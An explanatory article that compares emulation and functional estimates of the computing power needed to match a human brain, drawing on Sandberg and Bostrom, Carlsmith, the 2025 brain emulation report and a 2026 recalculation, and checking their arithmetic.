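# Brain Emulation Compute and Functional Brain-Compute Estimates in AI Forecasting

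## Two ways to express a brain in computing power

A brain-compute estimate is a figure for how fast a computer would have to run to stand in for a human brain. Most authors give it in arithmetic operations per second. Published figures go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958, and they differ by factors of thousands, billions and more.

Part of the spread comes from uncertainty about the brain, but a larger part comes from the two meanings of "stand in for". The computer might have to copy a particular brain piece by piece, so that the copy behaves as the original would and for the same reasons, or it might only have to perform the brain's tasks (reading, planning, recognising a face) by any method that succeeds. Estimates for copying start near 10^18 operations per second and rise steeply with the level of detail, while estimates for performing the tasks cluster near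 10^15.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells, and an adult human has about 86 billion of them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, puts 69 billion of these in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. Incoming signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the axon to its many endings.

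Each ending meets another cell at a synapse. A spike that arrives there may release a chemical, which crosses a narrow gap and shifts the voltage of the receiving neuron. Modellers usually represent the size of that shift with a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two cells, which is one of the ways brains learn.

Synapse counts are less accurate than neuron counts. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. The best count covers only the neocortex, the outer sheet of the cerebrum, and comes to 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%.

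Firing rates are even less certain. Recordings from human patients, mostly in the cortex and hippocampus, often show baseline averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second (hertz, or Hz), and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 Hz or more during a task. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long investigation for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) prefers a brain-wide average of 0.1 to 1 Hz, mainly because spikes use so much energy. A 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the quiet ones. The energy argument is probably the better guide to a whole-brain average, but the disagreement matters because a tenfold difference in the firing rate changes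 any estimate that counts spikes by the same factor.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP/s measures how much is done per second. A job of 10^18 FLOP takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, on a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s.

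An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^18 is three orders of magnitude (1,000 times) larger than 10^15. For scale, in 2020 a V100 graphics chip ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion, ran at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

A figure in FLOP/s describes the computer and doesn't assume that neurons do arithmetic. It leaves out memory and the links that move data, which Carlsmith assumes are always sufficient to keep the arithmetic units busy. This is rarely true for real brain models. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that their main computational bottleneck today is reading and writing data fast enough, rather than calculating. A computer with enough FLOP/s could therefore still be unsuitable for running a brain model.

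### Emulation and simulation

The standard vocabulary for copying a brain comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. They borrowed "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. Zanichelli and colleagues keep and sharpen the distinction between emulation and simulation. Both match a system's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, but an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, down to whatever level of biological detail its builders have chosen, while a simulation need not reproduce those causes.

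Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has state X(t), rule F and output function G. The second system simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A simulation can use any F that produces the right outputs, so it could need less computing power than an emulation.

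Read strictly, the definition rules out brains, because they very likely contain chaotic dynamics. Tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, so no copy could track its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict standard, which requires the copy's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Whatever such a copy does is something the original might have done.

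Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory trace, or report that there was none. No amount of extra computing power would give the diary model this ability, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

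The definition of emulation doesn't specify how much detail to copy. An emulator of an old computer copies the bits in memory and ignores the electronics underneath, which everyone agrees is the right level of detail, but nobody knows the right level for a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by minimum requirements on features such as wiring, cell types, plasticity and time resolution, and they count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the minimum requirements is only a candidate, and how faithfully it predicts the behaviour of a real brain is measured separately.

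Other writers use these terms more loosely. Neuroscientists routinely call any computer model of neurons a brain simulation, including models that aim to reproduce internal causes. Schons writes that language models are not brain simulators, since their architecture differs from the brain's, even though the diary model clearly fits the 2025 definition of a simulation.

### Copying a brain and doing its work

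An emulation estimate is the FLOP/s needed to run a whole brain emulation in real time, at a stated level of detail. The idea is to copy a particular brain, but Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals. A copy that preserves one person's memories would be a further step.

A functional estimate is an estimate of the computing power needed to do what a brain does. Carlsmith gives the most careful definition, in which a task is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average referee would. A number of FLOP/s is big enough if, with the right software, it suffices for any such task that a human brain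 can perform. The definition excludes consciousness and personal identity to the extent that they are more than input and output.

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can study the steel bridge and work out a number of bricks that would surely do the same job. You will not have found the smallest number that would do, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge equals. Similarly, a functional estimate is an amount of computing power that ought to be enough to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The 10^15 figure is based mostly on counting signals between neurons, so a functional estimate can come from studying the brain's mechanisms and still describe the computing power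 needed for tasks.

One could also ask how many FLOP/s are needed to do the tasks *in a brain-like way*. Carlsmith points out that it is hard to choose how brain-like the computation must be. If the requirement is very loose, this becomes the functional question. Each detail added beyond that raises the estimate, and there is no obvious place to stop. An emulation estimate is therefore close to meaningless unless its level of detail is given.

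### Kurzweil's two figures

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave both kinds of number in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that matching the brain's function would take about 10^16 calculations per second, and that uploading, meaning the transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer, would take about 10^19. He hedged both figures, and calculations per second are not quite the same as FLOP/s.

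To estimate the computing power needed to match the brain's function, Kurzweil scaled up from programs that already did the job of some part of the brain. Software that located sounds as well as people do needed about 10^11 calculations per second, and the matching brain regions hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which gives about 10^14 for the whole brain. A model of a patch of cerebellum with 10^4 neurons needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which gives 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil then adopted 10^16 as a more conservative figure, though later functional estimates are close to the calculated range of 10^14 to 10^15.

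The higher figure applies if the aim is to capture one person's knowledge, skills and personality, for which Kurzweil thought it *may* be necessary to model individual neurons and their parts. The arithmetic runs as follows:

- 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each make 10^14 connections.
- A connection that resets in five milliseconds can act 200 times a second, for roughly 10^16 events per second.
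- Each event takes about 10^3 calculations, to capture the complicated interactions inside dendrites, and the total is 10^19.

Kurzweil regarded this as an upper bound, and Carlsmith classes it the same way. It is a generous one because the second step assumes that every connection always works at its maximum rate. At Carlsmith's average rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same multiplication gives 10^16 to 10^17, which is close to Kurzweil's own functional figure. The higher total holds only if the program updates every connection at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived.

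### The size of the gap

The table sets four emulation estimates against a functional estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Emulation estimate (FLOP/s) | What the copy contains | Source | Ratio to 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | Every neuron and connection, with simple spiking neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 1,000 |
| 10^19 | A human-scale network of simple model neurons | Schons | 10,000 |
| 10^22 | Neurons split into segments, each with its own electrical state | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10 million |
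| 10^25 | The same, plus the concentrations of many chemicals in finer segments | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10 billion |

The roadmap's scale extends past both ends of the table. Its lowest estimate, for modeling groups of neurons instead of single cells, is 10^15, the same as the functional estimate. Its highest, for modeling individual molecules, is 10^43. The support for the range from 10^18 to 10^25 comes from an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, where participants expected the necessary level of detail to fall within it. Carlsmith notes that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended. The poll is weak evidence for the range, which spans seven orders of magnitude. That is wider than the gap of three orders between its low end and the functional estimate.

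### Why forecasters want the numbers

Forecasters use the functional estimate in AI timelines, which are forecasts of when machines will be able to do what people do. The classic method extrapolates the growth of computing power to the year when it reaches the brain's figure. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed how Kurzweil used such a figure to reach a date. In this reconstruction, a thousand dollars would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world would spend about 10^12 dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add at least 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains together if each brain runs at 10^16. By the mid-2040s a year's output would be a billion times larger, and Kurzweil put the Singularity, a profound transformation of human capability, at 2045. AI Impacts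 could see no clear reason why the Singularity should come at that particular multiple.

How much an error in the brain estimate changes the forecast date depends on how fast hardware improves. Kurzweil estimated that a thousandfold error would delay the date by only about eight years. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the price of ordinary computers and expected a million dollars to buy 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023 and 10^18 in 2042, so the same thousandfold increase would take 19 years.

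An AI system also needs training as well as hardware. In machine learning, developers train a model by running it on examples or practice games and repeatedly making small changes to a large set of adjustable numbers so that the results improve. Training is done once, and the computation it takes is given as a total in FLOP. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes more computation with every use. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained on about five million games. A functional estimate is a figure for inference, but it bears indirectly on training because training a model requires running it many times. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on the 10^15 figure to study when developers could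 afford to train various kinds of system.

The emulation estimate gives the computing power needed for an alternative route to human-level software, which is to copy a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator's builders would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand how intelligence works. Someone who doubts that researchers will ever learn to write or train a human-level program can still ask how much computing power it would take to run a copy of an existing brain.

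## Counting the operations needed to emulate a brain

Almost every emulation estimate comes from one multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of parts × FLOP per update × updates per second

The parts are whatever the program tracks, such as neurons, synapses or molecules. The FLOP per update is the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate a part's next state from its current state and inputs. The simplest common model of a spiking neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when they reach a threshold. This takes about 5 FLOP per simulated millisecond, according to a 2004 review by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that Sandberg and Bostrom use for their compute estimates. At that rate, 86 billion neurons need only 4.3×10^14 FLOP/s, which is less than the functional estimate of 10^15. Simulating the connections takes much more compute, because each neuron has thousands of them.

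The number of updates per second depends on the fastest process the model has to follow. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of the two cells they connect fired first, and a difference of less than five milliseconds can matter. To be safe, Sandberg and Bostrom assume an emulation needs time steps of roughly a millisecond or less. Ion channels, the protein pores that let current through a cell's membrane, open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so a model that follows them has to update about 10,000 times a second.

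### The 2008 figures

The 2008 roadmap applies this multiplication at increasing levels of detail. For four of these levels, the table lists the inputs, their product, and the total that Sandberg and Bostrom printed.

| What the program tracks | Parts | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Product | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
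| Single spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of neuron segments | 10^15 segments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Chemistry of finer segments | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

The coarsest model with a processing figure treats the brain as 10^8 groups of about a thousand neurons each. Its total matches the functional estimate only by coincidence, since the model contains no individual neurons whose signals could be counted. The low total shows that emulation requires a lot of compute only when it has to copy single cells.

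*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), requires a minimal brain emulation to model every neuron individually. Each must be at least a point neuron, a model cell with no spatial extent that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. A model that represented only groups of neurons would not qualify, however well it predicted behaviour.

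A program that models each spiking neuron as a single point has to update every connection each millisecond. A compartment model also divides each neuron into segments short enough to have a nearly uniform voltage, then solves equations for the currents that cross each segment's membrane and flow between neighbours. Dendrites branch so often that many segments can be no longer than about 10 micrometres. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of segments, which gives about 10^4 per neuron. They think this level of detail may be necessary because dendrites appear to do some computing that a point neuron can't reproduce.

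The 10^25 figure is for a model that also includes the cell's metabolome, the small molecules that take part in its chemistry. This model has ten times as many segments and tracks the concentrations of about 100 substances in each. The arithmetic per update and the time step stay the same, so the added segments and substances account for the whole thousandfold increase over 10^22.

### Errors in the arithmetic

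Two of the four printed totals don't match their inputs. For spiking neurons, 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 is 10^19, but the printed total is 10^18, which would be correct for 10^14 connections. The error matters little, because a more recent count of 1.7×10^14 synapses gives 1.7×10^18.

The units in the compartment estimate are inconsistent. Sandberg and Bostrom label the computation as 10^3 FLOP per *millisecond* per compartment, but the printed total requires multiplying this by 10^4, the number of time steps in a second. Multiplying by the 10^3 milliseconds in a second gives 10^21, a tenth of the printed total. The label is probably right, because 10^3 looks like a rounding of the 1,200 FLOP per millisecond that Izhikevich's review gives for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. The chemical model uses the same 10^3 and 10^4 without stating a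 unit, so its total of 10^25 may also be ten times too high.

The 1,200 appears again in an appendix that lists earlier estimates of the brain's computing power. Its last row has 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, at 1,200 FLOPS per compartment, for a total of 1.2×10^18. But this total covers only one millisecond. A full second takes 1.2×10^21 operations, which agrees with the corrected compartment figure. This error is more misleading than the other two, because anyone who relied on the row would conclude that a brain of highly detailed neurons takes no more computing power to run than a brain of very simple ones.

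The same row misprints the memory figure as 1.12×10^28. Its inputs, 14 one-byte values per compartment, give a total of 1.12×10^17 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the misprinted number as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable" and note that a tenfold increase in complexity delays their forecast by only about five years. That is a fair defence of a rough forecast, but a weaker one when others quote the totals without the inputs, as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* does with 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25.

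### The 2025 update

Zanichelli and colleagues made new counts of operations for two models, which they offer as simplified reference points. The simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are point neurons whose voltage drains back towards its resting level between inputs, and synapses that deliver a pulse of current with a fixed shape. The more detailed model gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which is probably enough to capture some of the computation in dendrites. It also has Tsodyks-Markram synapses, whose strength rises or falls briefly after recent spikes. Both models are clock-driven, meaning the program updates every neuron and synapse at every time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds.

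For a human brain the detailed model needs about 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, breaks this total down using the data files behind the 2025 report. One neuron takes 345 FLOP per step and one synapse takes 8, but there are 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses:

- Neurons: 8.6×10^10 × 345 × 10^4 = 3.0×10^17 FLOP/s.
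- Synapses: 1.7×10^14 × 8 × 10^4 = 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s.

Synapses account for 98% of the computation. Even if each took a single FLOP per step, together they would need 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s. Any program that updates every synapse this often will therefore need more than 10^18 FLOP/s, however simple its neurons are.

The web summary rounds the human figure to 10^19 and gives 5×10^15 to 10^16 for a mouse. The roadmap puts the mouse's synapse count at 0.1% of the human count, so the human and mouse figures are consistent.

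The detailed model needs much less compute than the corrected 2008 figure of 10^21 for compartment models, almost entirely because it uses five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. The equations are of the same kind, and the compute per compartment is similar. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that highly realistic neurons could need hundreds of compartments. At about 230 per neuron, the neurons would need as much compute as the synapses, and at 500 the total would reach 4.3×10^19.

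The model also leaves out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so the emulation could not form new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a brain model with no synaptic change at all to resemble a severely confused person with permanent amnesia for new events. The model also omits neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. The count covers only running a finished model. Fitting one to experimental data could also take a lot of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

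A virtual body and surroundings would add very little computation. The roadmap's allowance for a convincing environment is several hundred trillion FLOP/s, well under a thousandth of 10^19 FLOP/s.

### The 2026 recalculation

If a program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, more than 99.9% of the updates happen when no spike has arrived, because cortical neurons fire so rarely. An event-driven program avoids this by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expected this change to cut computing needs by "a couple orders of magnitude". djbinder added an allowance for long-term plasticity, then calculated the reduction in detail and arrived at a revised requirement of about 3×10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

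That calculation is in appendices written mostly by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and djbinder describes them as rough. The main steps are:

1. Start from 1.4×10^19 and double it for plasticity, giving about 3×10^19.
2. Divide by 25 for event-driven updates, with a plausible range of 10 to 50, giving 1.2×10^18.
3. Divide by 2 for lower numerical precision, giving 6×10^17 as the central estimate.

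Event-driven simulation reduces the total compute about 44-fold, much less than the 800-fold reduction for synapses alone. Between spikes, the quantities that describe a Tsodyks-Markram synapse decay exponentially, so the program can wait for the next spike and then calculate their values. This takes about 100 FLOP per spike. At an average of one spike per second, a synapse therefore needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. Neurons need as much compute as before, because the Hodgkin-Huxley equations have to run at every step whether or not spikes arrive. The 3×10^17 FLOP/s they require is a very small part of the clock-driven total but almost all of the event-driven one.

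Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven synapses would reduce the detailed model's compute requirements by "several orders of magnitude" for all the organisms they consider. But their own figures limit the reduction for the human brain to 47-fold, even if simulating the synapses took no computation.

djbinder then lowers the saving to 25-fold because graphics chips handle scattered memory badly and have to wait for messages from one another. Those delays make a run slower, but they don't add any arithmetic. Lower precision has the opposite problem. Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second, but the number of operations stays the same. The 2025 report had also already assumed 16-bit operations. The second and third steps therefore mix the work to be done with the speed at which hardware does it, and the result isn't strictly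 a count of FLOP/s.

Plasticity is the least certain step. Several kinds need little compute. A rule that adjusts synapses according to spike timing runs only when spikes occur, and slower processes such as the growth of new connections need an update at most once a second. A rule that depends on the calcium concentration inside each synapse could need much more, because that concentration changes continuously. According to the appendix, tracking calcium at the full 10,000 steps a second would roughly double the compute needed for a synapse. But the appendix also gives an increase closer to fivefold if calcium needs 1,000 updates a second. These estimates can't both be right, because fewer updates can't require more compute.

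A direct count avoids most of these problems. The one below uses an average firing rate of 1 Hz and assumes that a calcium update requires the same 8 FLOP as an ordinary synapse update, which a doubling implies.

| Component | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, every 0.1 ms | 8.6×10^10 × 345 × 10^4 | 3.0×10^17 |
| Synapses, once per spike | 1.7×10^14 × 100 × 1 | 1.7×10^16 |
| Spike-timing plasticity, once per spike | 1.7×10^14 × 100 × 1 | 1.7×10^16 |
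| Calcium, 100 times a second | 1.7×10^14 × 8 × 100 | 1.4×10^17 |
| Total | | 4.7×10^17 |

This falls inside djbinder's range, so the headline figure holds up even though some of the steps behind it don't. Tripling the firing rate would add only 7×10^16, but updating calcium 1,000 times a second would take 1.4×10^18 on its own and push the total above the range, unless the program could calculate calcium only when spikes arrive.

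The revised figure is also less of a departure from earlier work than the large saving suggests. The roadmap borrows a standard formula for the cost of a clock-driven simulation:

cost per second = c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron, while c_U and c_P are the computation needed for one neuron update and one spike delivery. The formula counts a synapse only when a spike passes through it. With a firing rate of 1 Hz, 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, N/dt and F × N × p are equal, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that clock-driven and event-driven programs should run about equally fast. The 2025 count instead includes every synapse at every step. NEST, an existing brain simulator, handles Tsodyks-Markram synapses spike by spike, so about 5×10^17 FLOP/s is a better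 estimate of the arithmetic necessary for this model than 1.4×10^19.

One real simulation provides a rough check on these estimates. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. Wang and Aimone (2024) observe in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that this was roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, which they put at 10^15, and used roughly a tenth of an exascale machine's 10^18 FLOP/s. They conclude that today's largest computers are in the right range for modelling every synapse.

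According to djbinder, the simulation ran about 120 times slower than real time. To run in real time at the same efficiency, it would have needed hardware rated at about 10^19 FLOP/s for its 47.8 trillion synapses alone. Much of that capacity would probably sit idle waiting for data, so the run is better evidence of the size of machine required than of the amount of arithmetic.

### Which level of detail is enough

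Given a list of parts and a set of equations, the number of operations needed to run them is fairly easy to estimate. The 2008 and 2025 counts for compartment models agree to within a factor of about two per compartment, and the disputes above are mostly about how to count operations. But the calculation doesn't test whether the list of parts is the right one. One estimate in the roadmap's appendix treats the brain's microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape, as computing elements that switch every nanosecond. It arrives at 10^28 FLOP/s, but the size of that figure is not evidence that microtubules compute anything.

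More biological detail doesn't always make simulated spiking more accurate. In his review, Izhikevich also scored neuron models on how many features of real neurons' firing they could reproduce. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations reproduced 19 using 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, while a two-variable model of his own reproduced 21 using 13. Izhikevich's model doesn't represent ion channels. Whether it could replace the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in an emulation depends on whether the missing biophysics affects the network, for example by shifting the exact timing of spikes. Wang and Aimone suggest that adding learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons, not synapses, the main source of computation, and could take brain simulations far beyond the capacity of conventional supercomputers.

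Only experiments can settle how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building a reference model at the highest possible resolution, then removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changed. Zanichelli and colleagues want to start with small animals, collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals to find out which features a faithful emulation requires. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and a model of its roughly 300 neurons fits easily on a single modern graphics chip, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated the whole animal.

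## How estimates near 10^15 operations per second are derived

Most estimates near 10^15 FLOP/s start from a count of the signals that pass between neurons. Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt, after consulting more than 30 experts, and tried four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells in just enough detail to match what the brain can do.
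- The functional method takes a program that already does the job of some part of the brain and scales up.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling.
- The communication method reasons from how fast the brain can move information around.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary, puts the most weight on the mechanistic method.

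### One FLOP per signal

A process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model therefore needs to reproduce those signals and can leave out any chemistry that doesn't affect them. In Carlsmith's version the computation has four parts:

FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

At Carlsmith's preferred firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission.

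The lower allowance covers one addition per arriving spike, in which the program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The weight doesn't have to be very precise. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The upper allowance covers the change in a real synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP. The rest is a margin for complications the simple model leaves out.

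The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith compares several neuron models, and three of them define the range.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-variable model, updated every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, updated every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

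Carlsmith calls the Izhikevich model a decent default and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are probably overkill for matching the brain's performance. Neurons need about as much computation as synapses in this estimate, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons, because the program updates every neuron at each time step but updates a synapse only when a spike arrives.

None of these three models includes dendrites, which may do some computing of their own. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that dendrites might not add much to the compute required. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and a final non-linear step, such as a threshold, takes perhaps 10 more. If ten dendritic branches each apply a non-linear step before the cell body does, the total rises from 1,010 to only 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a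 tree, they can't have more of these steps than inputs, so the increase is at most about elevenfold.

This argument works best if the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every time step. Carlsmith's budget counts an input only when a spike arrives, so at one spike per second per input, each neuron needs only about one addition per millisecond. Dendrites would need far more computation. If the program updates a hundred branches per neuron every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, it would need 1,000 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is already the top of the range.

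The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Hebbian rules, which change a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it connects, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI models, roughly doubles the computation a network would need without learning. Carlsmith's allowance of up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike is more than enough for either method. It might not be enough if, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording has suggested, the brain also learns by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

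Carlsmith adds no compute for the brain's other signals, arguing that most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. In part of the pituitary gland, for example, a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptide, a relatively large signalling molecule. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

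The case for ignoring electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell, is weaker. They are thought to be less common than chemical synapses, but a program might have to update them 1,000 times a second, compared with once a second for chemical synapses. They would then need to be more than 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to add little to the total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts seem to regard their role as minor.

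Carlsmith's estimates for synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning have similar ranges, up to 10^17 operations per second. He explains in a note that the three analyses weren't fully independent. He began with 1 FLOP per arriving spike and then looked at what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. The range is best read as the result of one simple model with a generous margin, and 10^15 is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

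The most important choice is to treat synapses as event-driven, counting no computation for them between spikes. Carlsmith acknowledges that this choice "is doing a lot of work", since clock-driven updates every millisecond would raise the total to at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

### Older versions of the same calculation

Carlsmith's list of earlier estimates draws on an appendix to the roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. Many of the estimates multiply a synapse count by a firing rate. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did this in 1989, Bostrom in 1998, Kurzweil in 1999, Sarpeshkar in 2010 and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins instead. The last column of the table shows each synapse-based estimate recalculated at one spike per second.

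| Estimate | Synapses | Rate per second | Operations per event | Published total per second | Total at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 | 2.5×10^15 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 | 10^14 |
| Sarpeshkar | 2.4×10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6×10^16 | 1.2×10^16 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Thagard | Counts proteins | | | 10^21 | |

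The units vary (Bostrom's five operations are five bits per signal), and Sarpeshkar meant his total as a lower bound, but the firing rate clearly explains much of the difference. Rates of 100 or 200 spikes per second are far too high for a brain-wide average, and with realistic rates most of the totals fall to around 10^15 or below.

Several authors arrived at similar figures, but they all made the same assumption about what to count, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. Carlsmith points out that if the basic approach is wrong, none of these estimates is a good guide.

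### Is a synapse the right thing to count?

Thagard objects that the brain's processors might include its proteins as well as its neurons, since proteins also respond to signals and change one another's behaviour. However, he multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17 instead of 10^20. If the published total of 10^21 depends on that step, it should be about 10^24.

More importantly, a count of proteins doesn't show how much they contribute to the brain's performance. Many keep the cell alive or build its parts, and a program that only has to match the brain's abilities doesn't need to do either. Unfamiliar machinery can also look more complicated than the job it does. If a long chain of chemical reactions only keeps a running count of recent spikes, a program can keep that count directly.

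Including chemistry doesn't necessarily lead to enormous estimates, either. The biologist Upinder Bhalla suggested in 2014 that chemical computation amounts to about a million computations per second in each neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is 10^17 computations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range.

Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted were open to much higher figures. Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, so there is no reason to expect a simple design. Eric Jonas thought that computation in dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more compute than a model that simply adds up its inputs. Carlsmith accepts that nobody can rule this out, but he doesn't think ignorance about a mechanism is a reason to expect it to need a lot of computing power.

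Counting synapses may also give too high a figure, because a synapse might be more like a transistor than a finished arithmetic operation. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers used the mechanistic method to estimate the speed of a V100 graphics chip, which has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, the estimate would be 2×10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's actual speed.

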